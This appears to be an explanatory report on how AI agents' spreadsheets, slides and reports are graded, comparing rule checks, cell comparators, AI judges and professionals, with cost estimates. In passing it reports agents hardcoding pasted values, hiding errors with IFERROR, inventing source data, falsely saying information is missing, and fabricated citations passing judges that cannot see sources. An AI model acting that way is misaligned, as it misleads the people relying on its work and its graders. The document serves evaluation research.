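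The two highest figures come from easier tests. The 91% in *InfoVis* leaves out every pair that either the people or GPT-4.1 rated equal, nearly a quarter of the possible total. The five image generators may also have differed widely in quality. In *SlideGen*, the researchers chose the formula's two settings to match people's ratings of the same 13 decks, so the formula may do worse on new ones.

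When people rate each quality separately, models seem to agree with them more on text than on appearance. *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (2025), on turning research papers into web pages, reports Kendall correlations of 0.69 for readability, 0.36 for layout and 0.22 for visual appeal. Pan and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of only 0.22 between GPT-5.2's and people's scores for slide layout. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Spearman correlations for the same data.

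GPT-5.2 also gave its own slides the highest average score of the ten systems it graded, while people gave them the lowest of the eight they rated. GPT-5.2's high score could reflect a bias towards its own work, or its difficulty in judging a slide's shape, since only 26% of its slides were close to 16:9, the smallest share of any system.

### Figures that disagree between files

A slide and a workbook can each look fine but contradict each other, for instance because an agent corrected the workbook after making the slide. In one DuMateBench task, the agent had to write a report whose figures matched the Word documents supplied. It gave the size of a trading lot as 2,000 shares instead of the 2,500 in the source, an error that no rendering check can catch.

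*EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that together require 343 files, and programs check whether the files are consistent with each other. When a deck or PDF also needs a visual judge, the programs count for 70% of the score and the judge for 30%, the reverse of DuMateBench's weighting. The best system averaged 31 out of 100 on these tasks, compared with 42 to 49 on tasks limited to slides, documents or spreadsheets. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) also requires agents to keep information consistent across files.

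A program can reliably compare two figures if someone has specified that they should match, but it has to allow for rounding. In this invented example, the workbook gives revenue as $4,213,500.

| File | Figure shown | Search for "4,213,500" | Workbook figure rounded to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | $4.2 million | Fail | 4.2: pass |
| Report | $4.31 million | Fail | 4.21: fail |

The simple search fails both files, although the slide is right. It can also pass a wrong file if the correct number appears somewhere else in the text.

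A model judge can work out that "sales" on a slide and "net revenue" in a workbook refer to the same thing, but only if it receives both files. DuMateBench's judges score each file separately. The judge for a slide gets the reference material, but the paper doesn't mention giving it the workbook the agent made alongside the slide. The judge could therefore miss a contradiction between the two files.

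Even a judge that opens all the files can make mistakes. BankerToolBench's judge was wrong most often when it had to trace values between sheets or files. It might be more reliable to have a model list the pairs of figures that should match and a program compare them.

A professional can also check a deck's numbers by tracing each important figure to its source, and may notice that a chart's title no longer fits its data. But this is slow for a deck with dozens of numbers, and a grader who ranks five decks in three minutes won't do it.

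Matching figures can also be wrong. If an agent copies an incorrect total from its workbook to its slides, the files still pass every consistency check.

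## Which errors each way of grading detects

No grader reliably finds every kind of fault. The table below compares how four kinds of grader handle ten common faults. Most of the evidence comes from MBABench, SpreadsheetBench 2, Finch and the experiments on people who inspect spreadsheets. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) adds evidence on missing rows.

A fixed-rule check is a program that works without a reference workbook. "Detects" means that a grader finds the fault in its normal work, though not every time. "Can detect if told to look" means that someone must first write a rule, criterion or instruction for that fault. An asterisk marks an entry based on reasoning alone.

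| Error | Fixed-rule file check | Cell comparator | File-inspecting judge | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Can detect if told to look: GAUGE tests whether the balance sheet balances | Detects: SpreadsheetBench 2 compares each target cell | Can detect if told to look: MBABench's judge, which had a reference, caught 6 of 6 planted cases | Can detect if told to look: people found half to three quarters of errors in most experiments |
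| Right value from wrong logic | Misses: the formula is valid* | Misses: the values match, as with MBABench's off-by-one range | Can detect if told to look: MBABench's judge read that formula and failed it | Can detect if told to look: has to open the formula* |
| Hardcoded value | Can detect if told to look: MBABench-2.0 rejects typed answers | Misses when it compares values, as with MBABench's pasted simulation | Can detect if told to look: caught 5 of 5 planted cases in MBABench | Can detect if told to look: many BankerToolBench graders had not checked |
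| Unwanted change elsewhere | Can detect if told to look: compares the file with the original* | Detects: 37 workbooks on SpreadsheetBench 2 failed for this alone | Can detect if told to look: Finch's judge receives a list of changes | Can detect if told to look: has to compare each sheet with the original* |
| Formula never calculated | Can detect if told to look: recalculation exposed outdated results in SpreadsheetBench 2's references | Misses: SpreadsheetBench 2's script reads stored results as they are | Detects: noticed missing results on SpreadsheetBench 2, though its verdicts varied | Misses: Excel usually calculates the formula on opening* |
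| Broken built-in check | Can detect if told to look: searches for error codes after recalculation* | Misses: the flag shows "OK" in both workbooks* | Can detect if told to look: reads the flag's formula* | Can detect if told to look: has to read the formula behind the flag* |
| Missing rows | Can detect if told to look: needs an expected count or total* | Detects: the reference contains the rows* | Can detect if told to look: GDP.xlsx gives its judge the expected items | Can detect if told to look: has to search the source, as GDP.xlsx's authors did |
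| Invented source data | Can detect if told to look: flags numbers absent from the sources, including correct calculations* | Detects: if the reference has a different value in that cell* | Can detect if told to look: needs the sources* | Can detect if told to look: has to trace each figure* |
| Unsuitable method or assumption | Misses: two older programs gave 5 useful flags in 970 chances | Detects: but SpreadsheetBench 2 also fails a defensible debt ratio | Can detect if told to look: reads the request and the formulas* | Can detect if told to look: people found 48% of planning mistakes |
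| Poor layout | Can detect if told to look: rules beat GPT-5.2 on slides | Misses: compares cell contents* | Can detect if told to look: needs images of the pages | Detects: formatting was a common complaint in GDPval |

In 25 of the 40 entries, the result depends on whether somebody told the grader to look for the fault. Unlike the other graders, the comparator needs no list of faults, because it treats every difference from the reference as an error. It detects half of the faults, and most of those it misses leave the compared values unchanged.

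### Exceptions and hidden error codes

A rule can also have exceptions that let errors through. MBABench-2.0's answer check accepts a cost with either sign, because firms differ on whether to show costs as negative numbers. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that booked a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. If that payment were $10,000, the check would accept +10,000 instead of −10,000 as the cost, but the cash balance would be $20,000 too high. The check doesn't allow this exception for balances, so it would catch the mistake if a question asked for the cash balance.

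Searching for error codes works only after recalculation. Some agents' workbooks showed #NAME? only when somebody recalculated them. This code means that Excel doesn't recognise a name in the formula. A program that searched the original files could have missed these errors.

An agent can also hide an error code with Excel's IFERROR function. The formula =IFERROR(B5/B6,0) divides B5 by B6 and shows 0 if the division fails. If B6 is empty by mistake, the reader sees a profit margin of 0% instead of #DIV/0!. MBABench-2.0 has a criterion against this, but it allows IFERROR for expected errors, such as a lookup in a period with no data yet. A program can list every IFERROR, but somebody has to decide which ones are justified.

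AutomationBench-AA, which gives agents tasks in simulated versions of business apps such as Gmail and Google Sheets, offers one way to detect unwanted changes. According to Artificial Analysis, programs check guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end. An agent that breaks one scores zero, whatever else it achieved. The same approach could detect changes to sheets that an agent has no reason to touch. It would work less well for a request to audit a whole workbook, because even a useful repair, like the live link in the buyout model, may fall outside the expected changes.

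A wrong method is harder to detect with a rule. One task in MBABench-2.0 asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function would give its value on 31 December 2026. An agent that forgets to move the result forward by 201 days still gets a plausible number. For example, at a discount rate of 10%, a company worth $100 million in December would be worth about $105.4 million in July. The formula returns no error, so an automated scan finds nothing, and a professional would have to know how NPV treats dates to catch the mistake.

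An AI judge can grade charts well when it has the right material. The chart tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* have expert-written criteria for both data and format. On charts by Claude Opus 4.6, the majority verdict of three AI judges agreed with people on 94.5% of criteria. The benchmark's usual judge passed about 62% of the criteria for that model, so passing everything would have produced much lower agreement.

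### Missing rows in GDP.xlsx

GDP.xlsx is a set of 70 requests about workbooks and data files, written by professionals in 13 fields for the data company Surge AI. A typical request is to work out which products a factory may start making. The agent has up to an hour with the file and replies in writing. The judge grades that reply and ignores any file the agent creates, so the benchmark tests whether agents find everything relevant in a workbook but not how well they make workbooks.

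One request was for "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break clause lets a tenant end a lease early. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 returned six tenancies that all belonged on the list, but it missed three others that qualified only because of a break clause. Their details were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them.

Two measures separate these results. Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent returned:

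precision = 6 ÷ 6 = 100%

recall = 6 ÷ 9 = 67%

Checking the returned rows measures only precision. A grader can confirm that each of the six tenancies exists and that its discount ends in the right period, but these checks can't detect the three missing tenancies, which have no rows in the answer.

A grader has to start from the source to find an omission. The expert who wrote the task did this beforehand and listed the expected tenancies in the rubric, so the judge can compare that list with the one in the agent's file and see which are missing.

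Without an expected answer, a grader could check a sample from the source file. Suppose the file has 50 tenancies and the answer leaves out three that qualify. If the grader picks ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) = 49.6%

Checking all 50 would cover every omission, but it would mean doing the task again. The grader also has to apply both conditions, because one who forgets about break clauses, as the agent did, won't notice the missing tenancies.

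Garre and colleagues use completeness criteria to require every item on a list and exclusivity criteria to forbid extra ones. Of the 70 rubrics, 39 contain both. If a rubric had only completeness criteria, an agent could pass by listing every tenancy in the file.

Other criteria are easier to meet by leaving things out. Some require correct details for a tenancy only if the answer includes it, and others forbid a particular mistake. An empty reply would meet 263 of the benchmark's 791 criteria, about a third. Averaging over all criteria would therefore reward some omissions, so the benchmark ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first with 38.3%, and the median for 20 model configurations was 19.3%. The tasks are built around work that AI models had got wrong, so agents probably do better on ordinary requests.

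A second case shows how much the scoring rule matters. A user wanted the codes that a medical database uses for housebound patients and for patients with arthritis. GPT-6 Astra correctly gave three of the eight housebound codes. It met four of the seven criteria, so it would have scored 57% if the criteria were averaged, but it failed under the strict rule. Anyone searching for patients with its answer could have missed everyone recorded under the other five codes.

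An agent can also wrongly report that information is missing. In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products and said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. A separate tab contained that information and showed that only one product was cleared. A grader can't verify such a statement from the reply alone.

The judge can open the source file and run code, but its instructions forbid it to complete the task. People reviewed every task in three rounds, covering the file, the request, the expected reasoning and the criteria. Garre and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's verdicts with human grades, so its error rate is unknown. They also don't name the model behind it. Matching names against a list should be easy for a current model, so the judge's verdicts on missing items may be more reliable than its other verdicts. The researchers chose which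 failures to describe, so those cases don't show how common omissions are.

Omissions occur in finished workbooks too. In MBABench-2.0, an agent left out the last of 46 quarterly loan payments. The remaining payments looked normal, but the workbook failed the check on its final answers. A cell comparator would also detect a missing payment, though it might overstate the error. If the missing row is near the top of a table, every later row moves up by one, and hundreds of correct numbers may no longer match.

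In a pairwise comparison like GDPval's, a grader can spot possible errors where the two files differ. If one lists nine tenancies and the other six, the grader has a reason to investigate, but comparing the files won't reveal the omission if both leave out the same three.

### Less visible failures in AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase makes omissions more likely by spreading information across many files. Its four simulated projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some criteria test whether the agent found requirements that appear only in those files.

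Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that weaker models most often missed relevant files or submitted something unusable or nothing at all. Stronger models more often left requirements unmet, including some hidden in the source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the stronger models, in its own words, as failing "more quietly".

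The published breakdown gives each type's share of a group's failures, not the number of failures. The made-up figures below show why that matters.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria failed, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Failed because of an overlooked requirement | 20 | 20 |
| Share of failures | 25% | 40% |

The stronger model overlooks no more requirements than the weaker one, but overlooked requirements make up a larger share of its failures. A reviewer would find fewer faults in its work but would have to search the sources to detect a larger share of them. Some faults would still be visible without that search, since incorrect analysis and formatting errors were common at every level.

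Pass rates also fell as criteria required more reading. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Claude Fable 5, which led at the launch in June 2026, met every criterion on just 3% of tasks. The leaders have changed since then, and the types of failure may have too. In December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

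Strong agents may also remove the faults that people notice first. At launch, the two models with the best presentation scores, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, looked at images 21 and 12 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks. A tidy file is therefore weak evidence that the agent was equally careful with the content.

The AA-Briefcase judges don't see the sources. They have instructions to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a criterion merely because they can't open the cited source. A fabricated figure with a precise citation could therefore pass, unless the rubric gives the correct figure. Invented drug-trial results like those in BankerToolBench could pass in the same way.

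Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, compares every deliverable with the source documents to catch fabrications that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. A submission with a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric.

### Combining graders

Two graders are most useful together when they examine different things. The combinations below follow from the first table, and no study has tested all of them.

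| Combination | What it can find | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator and formula check | Wrong values, and constants that match the reference | A wrong formula that gives the right value |
| Comparator, run again after changing the same input in both workbooks | Pasted constants and faulty formulas that matched by coincidence | Faults that only another input would trigger |
| Recalculation and a search for error codes | Uncalculated formulas and broken checks | Errors hidden by IFERROR, and checks that can never fail |
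| Judge with the source files and a list of expected items | Missing rows and invented figures | Items missing from the list |
| Layout rules and a professional | Overflowing text and pages that look amateurish | Faults in formulas that nobody opens |

Changing one of the quarterly figures in both workbooks could, for instance, expose MBABench's off-by-one range.

The errors detected also depend on how the graders' verdicts are combined. In the SpreadsheetBench 2 experiment by Hasanbeig and colleagues, the judge with the refined rubric failed none of the workbooks that the comparator passed. Rejecting files that either grader failed would therefore give the same results as using the comparator alone, while accepting files that either passed would mean accepting every wrong workbook that the judge passed.

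The comparator would probably work better if it listed the cells that differ and a judge or a professional decided which differences are errors. In the buyout model, the reviewer would check 46 cells out of about 4,450, and could accept the live link while still rejecting any real damage. This method would miss a pasted constant with the right value, because that cell would not appear on the list.

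Adding a professional to a judge also helps less if both overlook the same faults. Suppose a judge misses 11% of faults and a professional misses 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4.4% (0.11 × 0.40). If the professional misses everything the judge misses, together they still miss 11%. Telling the professional to concentrate on what the judge handles badly, such as whether the assumptions suit the company, should make their misses more independent.

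### When the rubric or the reference is wrong

Adding graders offers little protection if they all rely on the same faulty reference answer. A wrong reference, like those the audit found in SpreadsheetBench 2, can mislead the comparator, the judge and a professional who trusts it. All three may then make the same mistake, and their agreement could be misread as confirmation.

An expected list can have the same effect. Suppose the author of the tenancy task had overlooked a tenth qualifying tenancy. An agent that found all ten would break the exclusivity criterion and fail, while one that returned the author's nine would pass. The judge could open the workbook, but it would have little reason to look for the tenth because it is instructed not to do the task itself.

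A rubric can also be incomplete, like the one for the invented sales workbook. Hasanbeig and colleagues started with checklists that covered 38.5% of the required corrections on 27 tasks. Revising them after comparing three models' attempts raised the share to 48.6%, but revising them after a single model's attempt brought no such gain.

A program can test whether a balance sheet balances, and a person can trace figures to the original documents, without using the reference. But both checks can miss a misreading of the request. One agent in MBABench-2.0 used simple interest although the task called for the Canadian method, which compounds twice a year. On a $500,000 loan at 6%, dividing the yearly rate by 12 gives $2,500 of interest in the first month, while the Canadian method gives about $2,469. If the author of the reference had made the same mistake, the two workbooks would match, the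 balance sheet would balance, and the loan amount and rate would agree with the documents. A grader could find the error only by rereading the request and calculating the interest independently.

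## What grading costs in hours and money

An expert spends time on every file. A model judge or a cell comparator costs little per file but takes people a lot of work to set up. Which is cheaper therefore depends largely on the number of files.

### About 2,000 expert hours per model

GDPval's comparisons took over an hour each on average. Counting one hour for each, Patwardhan and colleagues needed this much expert time per model:

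220 tasks × 3 attempts × 3 experts × 1 hour = 1,980 hours

This is about a year of full-time work for one person. Grading all seven models would take nearly 14,000 hours.

The estimate counts "over an hour" as exactly one hour, so it is probably too low. It also leaves out the time spent recruiting graders and making the professionals' files. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, which suggests about 1,540 hours for 220 tasks, although the same files can be reused for every model. But graders could rank several deliverables together and may have read the request only once for all of them, so the total would be lower if the reported average doesn't already reflect that saving.

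At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, grading one model costs $198,000, and every $10 added to the rate adds about $20,000. Using one expert per attempt would cut the $198,000 to $66,000 but make the verdicts noisier.

### What the set-up hours include

The published set-up totals are hard to compare because they cover different work.

| Project | Expert hours | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| MBABench | Over 700 | Wording the rubric, planting errors, grading agents' workbooks to test the judge |
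| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Over 1,500 | Work on the tasks, including their reference workbooks |
| MBABench-2.0 | About 2,095 | Rubric, 101 tasks with solutions, judge and grading software |
| BankerToolBench | Over 5,700 | Writing, doing and reviewing tasks, writing rubrics, grading files |

MBABench's total of 700 hours is the closest to the time needed for a judge alone. Yen and colleagues used existing tasks, so the hours went into the rubric and into testing the judge. Two people with MBAs and three finance professionals did the work.

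Poeltl and colleagues wrote their tasks from scratch. Set-up took about 21 hours per task, excluding running the agents. The agents produced roughly 2,000 workbooks, so set-up took about an hour per workbook, similar to a single GDPval comparison. The time per workbook falls with each further agent they test.

Bankers spent 5,700 hours on BankerToolBench, or 57 hours for each of its 100 tasks. Doing a task took a banker five hours on average, but at least four bankers worked on each one, and many drafts never made it into the benchmark. Lau and colleagues say that bankers spent "hundreds of hours" on the rubrics, which suggests less than a fifth of the total. The total doesn't include the engineering work on the judge.

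The design of the rubric also affects how much work it takes to add a task. Someone adding a task to MBABench-2.0 only has to decide which of the optional criteria apply, whereas a new task in BankerToolBench needs a new rubric.

A model can do much of the rubric writing. The system that Hasanbeig and colleagues built used an average of 13.9 model requests and 575,000 tokens per task. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, and providers charge by the token.) It finished all 321 tasks in 4.95 hours, working on five at a time. The token count doesn't separate input from output, which providers usually price differently. At an assumed average of $5 per million tokens, each rubric would cost an estimated $2.90, the same as less than two minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour, and the whole set would cost about $920.

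Most of that expense comes from testing the rubrics, which requires the system to attempt the tasks and grade the attempts. Since testing on a single attempt didn't improve the rubrics, a developer could probably save most of the money by keeping the first draft. Testing against attempts by several models would cost more. The estimate leaves out the experts' work on the reference workbooks, which the system used to write its rubrics.

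A cell comparator also needs reference workbooks. It costs almost nothing to run, but expert work on SpreadsheetBench 2 took nearly five hours per published task. A developer can use the same reference workbook to grade any number of agents. But a firm with a new client job has to do the job to make the reference, so a comparator saves it nothing.

### Half a dollar to grade a set of files

In April 2026, BankerToolBench (Lau and colleagues) reported the average cost of running Gandalf, a judge that inspects files, on three models across the 13 tasks that bankers had also graded.

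| Model running Gandalf | Cost per task | Time per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 7 minutes | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.03 | 16 minutes | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $2.72 | 16 minutes | 89.5% |

These tasks had about 104 criteria each, so Gemini 3 Flash cost less than half a cent per criterion. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of criteria, a typical BankerToolBench task with 150 criteria would cost about $0.71 to grade, and all 100 tasks about $71. The actual cost may be lower, since the judge doesn't have to reopen every file for each criterion.

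The more expensive models were little or no more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more than five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash and was 1.3 percentage points more accurate, but 13 tasks are too few to show that the gain is real. Gemini 3 Pro cost four times as much as Flash and was slightly less accurate. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these prices mainly indicate the scale of the cost.

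Grading can still be a noticeable part of the budget for testing an agent. With the same agent software, an attempt at a BankerToolBench task cost $1.10 with GPT-5.2 and $2.00 with Claude Opus 4.6. Grading with Gemini 3 Flash adds 25% to 45% to those amounts, while grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs more than making the files. Poeltl and colleagues spent much more on the agents in MBABench-2.0, over $57,000 for roughly 2,000 attempts, or about $28 each. They still considered the price of grading when they chose GPT-5.6 Sol as their judge over the stronger Claude Fable 5.1.

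### When a judge becomes cheaper than experts

Suppose that setting up and validating a judge takes *S* expert hours, and that grading one file takes an expert *h* hours. If experts earn *w* dollars an hour and the judge costs *c* dollars per file, then grading *n* files costs

experts: *n* × *h* × *w*

judge: *S* × *w* + *n* × *c*

The two are equal when

*n* = *S* ÷ (*h* − *c* ÷ *w*)

MBABench's 700 hours, GDPval's one hour per grading, Gandalf's $0.50 and pay of $100 an hour give

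*n* = 700 ÷ (1 − 0.50 ÷ 100) = 703.5

The judge is therefore cheaper from the 704th file onwards. The figures come from different projects, so this is only a rough estimate. The hourly pay rate hardly changes the break-even point, because higher pay raises the cost of both setting up the judge and grading by hand. At $50 an hour, it is still about 707 files.

The number of experts per file matters much more. GDPval uses three, which makes *h* 3, and the judge becomes cheaper after 234 files. A developer testing one model at GDPval's scale has 660 files to grade, so the judge would pay for itself during the first test.

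*S* should include only the hours that the developer wouldn't need without the judge. If experts would grade with the same rubric, the hours spent writing it don't count. The hours spent writing tasks don't count either, so using the totals for MBABench-2.0 and BankerToolBench, which include them, would make the break-even point look later than it is.

A firm that checks 20 workbooks a month would take almost three years to reach 704. By then it would probably have had to switch to a newer model and validate the judge again. It could save some of that work by keeping the files experts had already graded. For example, running Gandalf on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the 13 validation tasks cost only about $35, because the bankers' verdicts already existed. But old files are less useful for validating a judge once agents start making different mistakes.

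The formula also leaves out any difference in accuracy between the judge and the experts. If the judge passes one more faulty file in every 100 than an expert would, and each costs $10,000 to fix, that adds an average of $100 per file, the same as the full cost of having an expert grade it.

### Having experts regrade a sample

Experts can estimate how many faulty files the judge misses by regrading a random sample of the files it passed. If the judge grades 10,000 workbooks, passing 8,000 and failing 2,000, any faulty workbooks it missed must be among the 8,000. Regrading the other 2,000 would reveal only workbooks the judge was wrong to fail.

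Suppose the experts find that 5% of the sample is faulty. That suggests 400 of the 8,000 workbooks are faulty. If all 2,000 workbooks the judge failed are also faulty, it missed 400 of 2,400 faulty workbooks, or 17%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for that estimate.

| Workbooks regraded | Found faulty | Plausible number of faulty workbooks among the 8,000 | Plausible share of faulty workbooks missed |
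|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 70 to 1,890 | 3% to 49% |
| 100 | 5 | 170 to 890 | 8% to 31% |
| 400 | 20 | 260 to 610 | 12% to 23% |

Experts who regrade 20 workbooks learn almost nothing about the judge's accuracy. With 100, they still couldn't tell whether it misses a twelfth of the faulty workbooks or nearly a third. Regrading four times as many workbooks roughly halves that range.

A sample without any faults would not prove that the judge misses none. If experts regrade *n* workbooks and find nothing wrong, the share of faulty ones could plausibly be as high as

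1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 workbooks this is 3%, which would mean about 240 faulty workbooks among the 8,000.

The arrangement is still far cheaper than having experts grade everything. At the prices above, setting up the judge costs $70,000, running it costs $5,000 and regrading 100 workbooks costs $10,000. The total is $85,000, compared with $1 million for experts to grade all 10,000 workbooks once. Regrading 400 workbooks instead of 100 would add $30,000, which seems worthwhile because the result would be so much more precise.

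However, regrading a sample measures the problem without fixing much of it. If there are 400 faulty workbooks and the experts find five, the other 395 still have passing grades. To catch more, the developer would have to improve the judge and rerun it, or pay experts to check many more files.

The estimate also depends on the experts noticing the faults. If they recognise only 60% of the faulty workbooks and find five in a sample of 100, the true number is about eight. The judge would then have missed 25% of the faulty workbooks instead of 17%. A larger sample would not correct this, but the developer could mix in workbooks with planted errors to see how many the experts catch.

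Experts can get more verdicts from each file by grading every criterion separately, as they did for MBABench-2.0, but those verdicts are worth less than the same number from separate files. An unusual layout, for instance, might cause the judge to miss several violations at once. If a workbook has *k* violations on average and the correlation between misses in the same workbook is *r*, then

effective sample size = number of violations ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

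The 12 workbooks that experts graded for MBABench-2.0 had about 220 violations, or 18 each. If the judge's misses within a workbook have a correlation of only 0.05, an assumed figure, these violations provide about as much information as 118 independent ones, and the plausible range for the judge's miss rate widens from 8–16% to 7–18%. The experts could learn more from the same number of verdicts by grading more workbooks on fewer criteria each, but they would spend more of their time opening files and working out how each workbook is built.
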